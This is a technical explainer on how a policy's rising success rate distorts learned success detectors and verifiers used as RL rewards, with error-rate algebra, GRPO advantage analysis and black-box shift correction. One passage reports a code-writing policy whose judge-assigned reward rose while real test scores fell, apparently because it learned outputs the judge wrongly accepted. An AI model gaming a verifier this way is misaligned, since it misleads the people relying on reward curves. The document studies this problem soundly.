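# Label shift in learned success detectors as a policy's success rate changes

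## Success detectors and the changing share of successful episodes

A success detector is a classifier that decides whether an attempt at a task achieved its goal. Success detectors are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The system being trained is called the policy, and it might be the controller of a robot arm that pushes a memory module into its slot, or a language model that answers mathematics problems. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a language model's single response to a prompt. A simple rule can check the outcome of some tasks, but for many others nobody can write such a rule, so engineers train a detector on examples and use its output as the reward. The models that grade language models' answers, usually called "verifiers"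 or "judges", are also success detectors.

Successful training can raise a policy's share of successful episodes from a few per cent to nearly all, but the success detector stays the same. It was trained on a fixed set of examples with a particular share of successes, perhaps half, and its scores and threshold suit that share. The change is called label shift if successes and failures each look the same as before and only the proportion between them has changed. Doctors face the same problem when a test from a season in which a disease is rare stays in use through an outbreak.

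### Building a detector

To build a success detector, engineers collect episodes, mark each one as a success or a failure, and fit a binary classifier to the marks. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm at Nvidia on four industrial insertion tasks, one of them fitting a busbar into a data-centre tray, and built a separate detector for each. An operator steered the arm by remote control through short runs and pressed a button to mark success. Every camera frame recorded during the press became a positive example and every other frame a negative one, which gave about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a part halfway in, a part seated crookedly, or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The classifier consists of a fixed image network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a few added layers trained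 to turn its output into a score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. The detector does not change once policy training begins.

PAKT follows an earlier recipe, HIL-SERL, which uses even less data. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes typically collecting 200 positive and 1,000 negative data points in about five minutes, and reports an accuracy above 95% on the evaluation data.

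A threshold discards the detector's confidence, since scores of 0.86 and 0.99 give the same reward. The alternative is to use the logarithm of the predicted probability of success as the reward. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots, defines the reward of a state s as r(s) = log p(e | s), where e is the event that the task is complete. A probability of 0.9 then gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. The package can also keep updating the classifier during the run, using states that the policy visits as new negatives. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar reward without training a detector. It shows a general video-language model the recording, adds a statement that the robot completes the task, and uses the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". With rewards like these, any error in the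 predicted probability changes the reward, even when a threshold would have classified the outcome correctly.

Google DeepMind's RoboCat, a single model that controls several kinds of robot arm, needed a success detector for each of many real-world tasks. In *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark only the moments when an episode changed from unsolved to solved or back, so an episode of 1,200 time steps typically needed fewer than five marks. The detectors were right about 90% of the time. The team used them to choose which task the robot should attempt next and to select successful episodes for further training, but counted successes by eye for the real-robot results it reported.

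In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) found it harder to detect success at folding socks. Hand-written rules about the folded sock's shape and area were wrong about 20% of the time. They then trained a classifier on 200 human demonstrations and roughly 700 hand-labelled robot attempts, and it still erred on about 15% of the validation examples. One common failure, a sock folded twice into a Z, is hard to recognise without depth information.

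### Error rates and precision

Accuracy figures like these are less informative than they appear, because accuracy depends on the share of successes in the test set. If the 95% figure for HIL-SERL came from data with the same mix as the training data, one success to five failures, a detector that rejected everything would score 83%. A detector that scored 95% might miss 30% of the successes and make no mistakes on failures, or it might catch every success and accept 6% of the failures. With the same error rates and a policy that fails nineteen times in twenty, the first detector would still accept only successes, while more than half of the episodes accepted by the second would be failures.

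It is better to count errors separately for successes and failures. The table gives the quantities that do this, with their values for an invented detector used as the running example. Half of this detector's labelled episodes are successes.

| Quantity | Meaning | Running example, labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, p | Share of episodes in a batch that really succeeded | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate, TPR | Share of real successes that the detector accepts | 0.90 |
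| False-positive rate, FPR | Share of real failures that the detector accepts | 0.10 |
| J (Youden's index) | TPR minus FPR | 0.80 |
| Acceptance rate, a | Share of all episodes that the detector accepts | 0.50 |
| Precision | Share of accepted episodes that really succeeded | 0.90 |

In a batch of 1,000 such episodes, 500 succeed and 500 fail. The detector accepts 450 of the successes and 50 of the failures, so 450 of its 500 acceptances are correct, a precision of 0.90. J measures how well the detector's verdicts separate successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that accepts both at the same rate.

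TPR and FPR are each computed within a single class, so they don't change when the share of successful episodes does. Acceptance rate and precision combine both classes and vary with that share. Accuracy also combines both classes, but in the running example the detector errs on 10% of each class, so its accuracy is 90% at any success rate and can't be used to detect a change in the mix.

Many robot success detectors judge single images, while the reward concerns a whole episode. A peg-insertion episode in PAKT can last 150 steps. If a detector checks every step, the first acceptance ends the episode, and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false acceptance, then about 14% of failed episodes will end in an acceptance. Real errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different. The rates in the table therefore have to come from whole episodes,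 judged the way the training loop judges them, and not from a frame-level validation score.

### Where the shares come from

The source is the labelled data that engineers used to train or calibrate a detector, and the target is the unlabelled episodes it must now classify. The success rate in the source mostly reflects which episodes were convenient to collect or what mix engineers chose, rather than how often any policy succeeds.

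Balance is the usual design. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, remark that developers commonly train vision systems on balanced classes although the classes in real tasks are rarely balanced. A robot-training system from Shanghai AI Lab does this explicitly. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, taught a model to judge completion from recordings of successful runs. Frames from the first 80% of a run count as incomplete, frames from the last 5% count as complete, and the stretch between gets no label. Each draw takes one frame of each kind from the same run, so the source success rate is exactly one half. (Every "incomplete" frame therefore comes from a run that went on to succeed, which is not quite what a failure looks like.)

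The share of successful episodes also depends on who produced them. Human demonstrations mostly succeed, and some teams discard the failures, but a policy's own episodes can fail much more often. In the counts that Bousmalis and colleagues published for RoboCat, people operating the arm succeeded in 94% of attempts to lift a toy apple and 94% of attempts to lift a strawberry. When the trained policy collected its own episodes, it lifted the apple 57% of the time and the strawberry 8% of the time. If a detector were calibrated on the human episodes, the success rate would be the same for both tasks during calibration but would differ widely between them on the policy's episodes.

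Policy training shifts the share of successful episodes further. The clearest published curve comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model to control simulated robot arms. Training raised the success rate from 1.6% to 74.4% on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks. The simulator checked each episode against the true state of the scene, so the reward needed no learned detector and the curve shows real successes. A curve drawn from a learned detector's rewards shows how often the detector accepts an episode, which includes any failures it wrongly accepts and leaves out any successes it misses.

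A policy's success rate can change just as much when the detector is learned. The Shanghai system raised success on four real-world tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. The table below compares the share of successes in four detectors' training data with the success rates of the policies the detectors were built for.

| Detector | Successes in the training labels | Success rate of the policy |
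|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 50% of frames | about 30%, rising to about 90% |
| Johannsmeier and Narang | about 33% of frames | 98% to 100% after training |
| *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* | about 17% of data points | 100% after training |
| Mirchandani and colleagues | 41% of trajectories | about 30% |

The source share does not match the policy's success rate in any of the four rows, except perhaps briefly as a rising success rate passes it. The comparison is rough because three of the rows compare shares of images with shares of episodes. Human help makes it less exact still. In both PAKT and HIL-SERL, an operator takes over when the policy gets into difficulty, often early in training and seldom later, so a batch of training episodes can contain more successes than the policy would achieve alone. For a detector that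 judges those episodes, the relevant success rate is that of the batch, including successes achieved with help.

A policy's success rate can also change without any further training. Mirchandani and colleagues ran a fixed policy for about 600 attempts at hanging an oven mitt on a hook. Its success rate dropped significantly over the day and recovered after the mitt was left unused for several hours. They suspect that constant handling slowly deformed the cloth.

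### Label shift and covariate shift

To say exactly what has changed between source and target, write x for the record of an episode (the images, or the text of a response) and y for its true label, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting their joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Under label shift, the success rate P(y) changes, but the distribution of episodes within the successes and within the failures, P(x | y), stays fixed. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the same definition for any number of classes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of episodes P(x) changes, but the probability that an episode with a given record is a success, P(y | x), stays fixed.

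As an example of label shift, suppose a policy folds socks and a detector judges each fold from a photograph taken afterwards. One ambiguous kind of photograph results from 10% of good folds and 30% of bad ones. If 50% of the folds in the detector's training data are good, 25% of the ambiguous photographs there show a good fold. The policy then improves until 90% of its folds are good, while good and bad folds each look the same as before. Now 75% of the ambiguous photographs show a good fold, so the detector's estimate of 25% is far too low, although it was correct for the data it was trained on.

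A change in the success rate does not by itself establish label shift, because covariate shift can also change it. Suppose a model predicts success from a photograph taken before the robot touches the sock, and the policy folds 80% of flat socks correctly and 40% of crumpled ones. If crumpled socks go from 20% of the episodes to 60%, the success rate falls from 72% to 56%, but the correct prediction for any given starting photograph does not change.

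Which assumption fits depends largely on the direction of causation. Following an observation by Bernhard Schölkopf and his co-authors, Lipton and colleagues connect covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. In their example, pneumonia causes coughing, so during an epidemic a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, while pneumonia patients cough just as they did before. A detector that examines the end of an episode is closer to this case, because the success or failure produces what the camera records. When the record leaves no doubt about the outcome, the two assumptions need not conflict, since P(y | x) is 0 or 1 both before and after the shift. They conflict when the record is ambiguous, as with a Z-folded sock seen from above.

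Under label shift, a fixed detector has the same TPR and FPR in source and target, as Lipton and colleagues prove. The detector's verdict depends on an episode only through its record. If the records of successes have the same distribution in source and target, the detector accepts the same share of them in both, and the same is true of failures. Engineers can therefore measure TPR and FPR once, on held-out source data.

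A real policy may not satisfy the label shift assumption, because as it learns, its late failures may look very different from its early ones. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes label shift and covariate shift as arguably the most popular assumptions about distribution shift, and notes that critics find either one alone insufficient for common adaptation tasks.

In the running example, the label shift assumption holds exactly, so the detector's TPR stays at 0.90 and its FPR at 0.10. The detector is applied to batches of 1,000 episodes at three points in the policy's training. Early on, 5% of episodes succeed, giving 50 successes and 950 failures. In the middle of training, 30% succeed, giving 300 successes and 700 failures. Late in training, 90% succeed, giving 900 successes and 100 failures. The source success rate remains 50% throughout.

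## When a changed success rate distorts the reward

Because the running detector's error rates stay fixed, only the success rate can change the share of episodes it accepts. In a batch with success rate p, accepted successes make up p · TPR of the episodes and accepted failures make up (1 − p) · FPR. The acceptance rate is their sum:

a = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR = FPR + J · p

The acceptance rate a rises linearly from FPR to TPR as the success rate p goes from 0 to 1. If an accepted episode earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a is also the mean reward. Label shift alone therefore cannot reverse the ranking of two policies as long as J (TPR − FPR) is above zero, because the policy that succeeds more often still earns more on average. The detector's errors shrink the gap in reward, though. When J is 0.8, raising the success rate by ten percentage points raises the mean reward by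 only 0.08.

The same holds when the reward is the detector's score or its logarithm. Under label shift, the average rewards for successes and for failures both stay fixed, so the mean reward is still linear in p. It increases with p if successes earn a higher average reward than failures, even when the scores are poor estimates of probability.

All this assumes constant error rates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to write Python programs while a judge with 4 billion parameters predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The reward from the judge rose while the policy's score on executed tests fell. This cannot happen on a single set of problems if TPR and FPR are constant and J is positive. There is some doubt about the cause because the judge scored training problems, while the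 executed tests covered separate validation problems. The most likely explanation is that the judge's error rates changed as the policy learned to produce programs that the judge wrongly accepted.

### Reported progress and accepted episodes

Even when the ranking is right, the mean reward is a poor substitute for the success rate. The table shows the running detector at each of the three stages of training.

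| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate, p | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate, a | 14% | 34% | 82% |
| Accepted episodes that really succeeded (precision) | 32% | 79% | 99% |
| Rejected episodes that really succeeded | 0.6% | 4.5% | 50% |

The acceptance rate overstates the true success rate below p = 0.5 and understates it above. The acceptance rate rises less than sixfold while the true success rate rises eighteenfold. Early progress is especially hard to see because doubling the success rate from 1% to 2% moves the acceptance rate only from 10.8% to 11.6%, and chance alone shifts the acceptance rate of a 1,000-episode batch by about one percentage point.

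Some detectors in use are much worse than the one in the running example. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) reports that RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model for computer code, accepted 53% of bad programs and rejected 23.3% of good ones, which gives a J of about 0.24. If those rates stayed fixed while a policy's success rate rose from 5% to 90%, the reward model's acceptance rate would rise from 54% to 74%. The detector in the running example would accept 54% of attempts only if the policy succeeded 55% of the time, so acceptance rates from different detectors are not comparable.

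Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the same inflation in programs graded by weak unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs. False positives earned reward in 8.82% of the episodes, and close to half of them were genuinely wrong code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed performance on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. A team reading the reward curve would have reported progress that did not exist, although the weak tests did little harm to the policy. A team that knows the error rates can solve the relation above for p.

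Precision matters when engineers discard rejected episodes and train the policy to imitate the rest, as the RoboCat team did. Their policy succeeded on 57% of apple lifts and 8% of strawberry lifts. If their detectors, which were about 90% accurate, had the same error rate on successes and failures, 92% of the accepted apple lifts would be real successes, but only 44% of the accepted strawberry lifts would be.

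Low precision does not by itself stop such training from working. In terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures,

odds among accepted episodes = odds among all episodes × TPR / FPR

For the detector in the running example, TPR / FPR is 9. If its mistakes were random in every round, a policy that starts at 5% success and exactly imitates its accepted episodes would reach 32% after one round, 81% after two and 97% after three. But a real detector tends to repeat its mistakes, and the policy imitates the failures that the detector accepted. The FPR could therefore be far higher in the second round, and the calculation would no longer hold. A stricter threshold can raise precision while successes are scarce, but it also rejects more of them.

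Rejected episodes become unreliable late in training. An engineer who collected them as examples of failure would mislabel almost none early in training but half of them late in training. This is a practical problem for mathematics checkers that compare text, because they can reject a correct answer over its notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited about 226,000 rejected responses for *TinyV* and found that 38.5% were correct, and fixing the false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

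### Group-normalised advantages

Most policy-training methods compare an episode's reward with the policy's usual reward. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that episode more or less likely. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for language models, the policy produces several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

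For rewards of 0 and 1, a large group with acceptance rate a has a mean of a and a standard deviation of σ = √(a(1 − a)). The advantages are therefore:

accepted episode: (1 − a) / √(a(1 − a)) = √((1 − a) / a)

rejected episode: (0 − a) / √(a(1 − a)) = −√(a / (1 − a))

Neither expression contains the true outcome, so a false positive receives the same advantage as a real success. The detector's rarer verdict receives the advantage of larger magnitude, so the harm from each kind of mistake depends on the success rate.

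The table adds two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. MaxRL (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*) divides by the mean reward instead, to give more weight to prompts the policy rarely solves.

| True success rate | GRPO: accepted / rejected | Dr. GRPO: accepted / rejected | MaxRL: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.5 / −0.4 | +0.86 / −0.14 | +6.1 / −1 |
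| 30% | +1.4 / −0.7 | +0.66 / −0.34 | +1.9 / −1 |
| 90% | +0.5 / −2.1 | +0.18 / −0.82 | +0.2 / −1 |

Under GRPO, a false positive receives an advantage of about +2.5 when 5% of episodes succeed and +0.5 when 90% do. A wrongly rejected success receives about −0.4 at the 5% success rate and −2.1 at 90%. MaxRL gives a false positive much more weight than GRPO does when successes are rare, but gives a false rejection the same penalty at any success rate. Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL improves test-time efficiency by up to 20-fold over GRPO, but they used a perfect verifier, so the gains may not carry over to a learned detector that makes errors.

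GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant success rate is the one on that prompt. A policy that solves 90% of its problems overall may still succeed in only 5% of its attempts at a hard one, and false positives on that problem matter as much as they did early in training. On a prompt that the policy never solves, a perfect detector would reject every response and the group would have no effect. With an FPR of 0.10 and independent errors, the detector would accept at least one failure in 57% of groups of eight. If it accepted only one, that response would receive an advantage of about +2.6. Such updates cancel out on average if the errors are random, but they add noise to training.

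### How random errors affect learning

Large advantages for individual mistakes need not send training in the wrong direction. The advantages of an accepted and a rejected episode differ by 1/σ. The detector accepts real successes at the rate TPR and real failures at the rate FPR, so their average advantages differ by (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this gap and use it to model how the success rate on a prompt changes during training. In the notation used here, their simplest equation is:

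dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate. The equation is a mean-field approximation, so it follows the average update and ignores the randomness of sampling. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the success rate rises towards 1 if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and falls towards 0 if J is negative. If J is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not its endpoint. A policy that never succeeds stays at a success rate of zero, whatever the detector's quality.

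Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect detector. Gupta and Joshi point out that this scaling is exact when advantages only subtract the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. For the running detector, whose J is 0.8, the gap J/σ is 50% of a perfect detector's gap at 5% success, 77% at 30% and 62% at 90%. The same error rates therefore slow GRPO most at the start of training, when learning is already slow.

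Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, on 10,239 Python problems and deliberately corrupting the unit tests' verdicts. They ran each setting five times. From a starting accuracy of about 12.8% on validation problems, the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% with J = 0.7 and 13.4% with J = 0. With J = −0.1, it fell to 0.16%. The change of direction near J = 0 is clear, but training stopped after 1,410 steps with the accuracies still apart, so it is unclear whether they would reach a common endpoint.

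Rad and colleagues also compared two detectors with the same J of 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model reached 16.0%. The other accepted every correct program and 70% of wrong ones, and the model reached 14.6%. They conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, but their equation implies that which error does more harm depends on the success rate. At 13% success, J/σ is about 1.55 for the detector with false rejections and 0.68 for the one with false acceptances. The two are equal at 50%. At 90%, J/σ is 0.68 with false rejections and 1.76 with false acceptances, so false rejections slow learning more. If a policy's success rate rises through training, the more harmful error could therefore change from false acceptances to false rejections.

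That might help to explain an opposite finding. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that false negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives. The equation would give that result if the models solved more than half of their attempts, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The same experiment casts doubt on the claim about endpoints, since the accuracy gap persisted when the models produced many more responses per prompt. (More responses make each update less noisy, but the equation needs more updates to close the gap, so the test is not decisive.)

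Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can also cause a lasting loss. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the success rate settles at a level that depends on J. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain the losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points that El Mansouri and colleagues observed with random errors, this kind of penalty and a fixed training budget.

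### Experiments with flipped rewards

Several teams have measured tolerance to random errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability. If a share f of verdicts is wrong in each class, J is 1 − 2f, so J is 0.2 at 40% flips and zero at 50%. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards of all responses to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50% the model failed to learn, as expected at J = 0. Llama-3.1-8B was far less tolerant. By Gupta and Joshi's reading, it collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4.

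The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks that bad detectors are tolerable. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, it still peaked at 70.21%. The model evidently had much of the ability already, and many kinds of reward could bring it out. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

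Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on a set of basic Python problems and flipped some of the rewards. When they flipped the rewards for a whole group of responses at once, performance late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at flip rates up to 20%. It was 2 points lower than clean training at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference from clean training at a 20% flip rate ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

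Flipping individual responses did more damage than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with none. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size, so at a flip rate of f the average update is the clean one multiplied by 1 − 2f. Flipping individual responses also changes the group's mean and standard deviation and how its responses rank. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite result, arguing that errors on individual responses would only slow convergence. A fixed success detector that misreads a single episode is closer to the individual case, so the whole-group results probably understate the harm from its errors.

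Zhu and Kang reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, and no level of noise was harmless. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss across five mathematics tests at 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points with 100%. But the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, so the reward favoured answers the model already tended to give. The result does not contradict the experiments with random flips, and neither a constant FPR nor J describes such errors well.

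### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Error rates don't show which episodes receive the wrong reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. Its theory covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and is trained with exact gradients. In the simplest case, the gradient for a response equals the response's probability multiplied by its advantage.

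A reward error is benign if the starting policy almost never produces the affected response, because the response's low probability keeps the resulting update small. An error is usually also benign if the wrong reward is below the policy's initial average reward, because training then doesn't make the response more likely. The exception is a response with the highest possible true reward, since rejecting it can hinder the policy's improvement. Harmful errors raise a poor response's reward enough that the policy shifts toward it, either permanently or for long enough to slow learning.

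A beneficial error withholds reward from a mediocre response that the policy produces more often than the best one. This keeps the policy from drifting towards the mediocre response and staying near it for an arbitrarily long time, as it can with the correct reward.

For a detector that returns 0 or 1, a false positive always receives more than the average reward, so it is benign only if the policy rarely produces that kind of failure. As the success rate rises, many failures become rare and their false acceptances matter less, while false rejections affect successes, which the policy now produces often. The beneficial category applies only when a task gives partial credit, such as some reward for inserting a part halfway. Shang and colleagues show that rewarding partly correct answers can hurt when the starting policy produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones.

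They also built versions of ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, that give more weight to harmful errors. These versions usually predicted the trained model's performance better than standard ranking accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Which uses need correction

The table assumes label shift, constant error rates and a positive J.

| Use of the detector | Effect of a changed success rate | Correction |
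|---|---|---|
| Ranking policies with the same detector | Order stays right; differences shrink by the factor J | None |
| Reporting the success rate | Acceptance rate is too high early and too low late | Solve a = FPR + J · p for p |
| Training only on accepted episodes | Many false positives when successes are rare | Stricter threshold or human checks early in training |
| Treating rejected episodes as failures | Many are successes when successes are common | Human checks late in training |
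| Advantages that subtract only the mean | Average signal keeps the factor J | None |
| Advantages divided by the standard deviation or mean reward | Influence of each kind of error changes; average direction stays right | Optional; most useful on very hard or very easy prompts |
| Reading a score as a probability of success | Score reflects the source success rate | Adjust to the current success rate |

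## Estimating the policy's success rate from the detector's verdicts

An engineer who knows a detector's error rates can solve the relation a = FPR + J · p for the success rate:

p = (a − FPR) / J

When the running detector accepts 34% of a batch, the estimate is (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.30. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests that miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people. Lipton and colleagues independently developed the same correction for classifiers with any number of classes and named it black-box shift estimation (BBSE). The method uses only the detector's verdicts, so it works even when the detector is biased or its scores are poor estimates of probability.

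### Assumptions and derivation

BBSE makes three assumptions:

- Successes look the same in source and target, and so do failures (label shift).
- Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. If all the labelled episodes were successes, nobody could measure the FPR.
- The detector's confusion matrix, which records how often each verdict goes with each true class, is invertible. With two classes, this means that J is not zero.

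The method works because label shift leaves a fixed detector's TPR and FPR unchanged. With x for an episode's record, S for source and T for target, the proof is:

P_T(verdict | y) = Σₓ P(verdict | x) · P_T(x | y) = Σₓ P(verdict | x) · P_S(x | y) = P_S(verdict | y)

The middle step uses label shift, which makes P_T(x | y) equal to P_S(x | y). The share of each verdict in the target is then a mixture of known rates with unknown proportions:

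P_T(verdict) = Σ_y P_S(verdict | y) · P_T(y) = Σ_y P_S(verdict, y) · w(y)

Here w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y) is the importance weight of a class, its share in the target divided by its share in the source. There is one such equation for each possible verdict and one unknown weight for each class, so the engineer can solve for the weights in four steps:

1. Run the detector on labelled source episodes that it did not train on, and record the share of episodes with each combination of verdict and true class. These shares form the confusion matrix C.
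2. Run the detector on the unlabelled target episodes and record the share μ that receives each verdict.
3. Solve C · w = μ for the weights.
4. Multiply each weight by the class's share in the source.

Half of the running detector's source episodes are successes, so accepted successes make up 45% of the source, accepted failures 5%, rejected successes 5% and rejected failures 45%. If it accepts 34% of the target episodes, the equations are:

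0.45 · w₁ + 0.05 · w₀ = 0.34

0.05 · w₁ + 0.45 · w₀ = 0.66

The solution is w₁ = 0.6 for successes and w₀ = 1.4 for failures. The estimated success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which matches the short formula. The full system is necessary only for detectors with more than two classes, such as success, partial success and failure. The weights are also useful for retraining a detector.

### Precision of the estimate

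Suppose the running detector accepts 136 of 400 unlabelled episodes, and engineers have measured its error rates on 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the estimate. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance:

SE = (1/J) · √[ a(1 − a)/m + (1 − p)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + p² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ]

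Here m is the number of unlabelled episodes, n₀ the number of labelled failures and n₁ the number of labelled successes. The verdicts alone contribute a standard error of about 0.030, and the uncertainty in TPR and FPR raises it to 0.041. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which includes small adjustments for limited data, runs from about 0.21 to 0.38. Collecting more unlabelled episodes could reduce the standard error only to 0.029, because the uncertainty in TPR and FPR would remain.

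Because the formula divides by J, a weak detector gives a very imprecise estimate. A detector with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has a J of 0.2 and accepts 46% of episodes when 30% succeed. The standard error from the verdicts alone is 0.125, and it rises to 0.22 when we include the uncertainty from measuring the TPR and FPR on 200 labelled episodes. The threshold that maximises J may not be the best one for the reward, so it can make sense to use different thresholds for the reward and for estimating the success rate.

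These figures treat the 400 episodes as a random sample of the policy's behavior. The share of successes in this batch alone can be estimated more precisely from the verdicts, with a standard error of 0.019. The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 responses to 50 prompts contain less information about the policy than 400 responses to 400 different prompts.

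An alternative is to label a random sample of the policy's current episodes and count the successes. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, at the three stages of training. The corrected estimates use 400 unlabelled episodes.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Corrected estimate, error rates known exactly | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
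| Corrected estimate, error rates from 100 labels per class | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Direct count from 200 fresh labels | 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

For a single batch, counting successes in 200 fresh labels gives a better estimate than the correction at every stage. But the correction can reuse the same 200 labels for every later batch, as long as the detector's error rates stay the same. Counting successes in 50 batches with 200 fresh labels each would take 10,000 labels.

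Lipton and colleagues also prove an error bound for any number of classes k. With n labelled and m unlabelled examples, and with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) · ( ‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m )

where ŵ is the estimated vector of weights, K is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. In the direction with the smallest value, even a large change in the weights barely alters the verdict shares, so solving for the weights magnifies the noise in those shares by up to 1/σ.

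For a detector with balanced source data and equal error rates on successes and failures, σ is J/2. This gives 0.4 for the running detector and 0.1 for the weak one, which makes 1/σ² 16 times as large for the weak one. For a perfect detector, σ equals the rarer class's share of the source data, which is only 0.17 with one success to five failures. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend balanced source data when nothing is known about the target.

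The bound is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating sample sizes. It applies only when n exceeds 80 · log n / σ², which for the running detector means more than 4,000 labelled episodes. For two classes, the standard error is the practical guide to choosing a sample size.

Lipton and colleagues tested the estimates on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with ten classes and a balanced source. They drew the target's digit shares at random, trained a small neural network on half of the source data and estimated the weights with the other half. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which weights the source images so that, as a whole, they resemble the target images. BBSE's error fell faster as the amount of data grew, and kernel mean matching became impractical beyond about 8,000 examples. BBSE did worse on very small data sets because half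 of the data went to training the network. A team that already has a trained detector would not need to set aside data for training. The experiment created its shifts by resampling a fixed set of images, so label shift held exactly, but it may not hold for a policy whose failures change as it learns.

### An alarm for a changed success rate

An engineer may want to check whether the success rate has changed before estimating the new one. Under the three assumptions, the verdict shares in source and target are equal exactly when the class shares are equal. The engineer can therefore detect a change from the detector's outputs alone, using a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from one distribution. Comparing outputs is much easier than comparing images or texts directly, because the outputs have only one dimension.

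Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST by removing some of the fives from the source data and comparing the network's outputs on source and target images. When they removed none, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images themselves, and almost as often as a test that used the true labels. Training the network longer made the test more sensitive.

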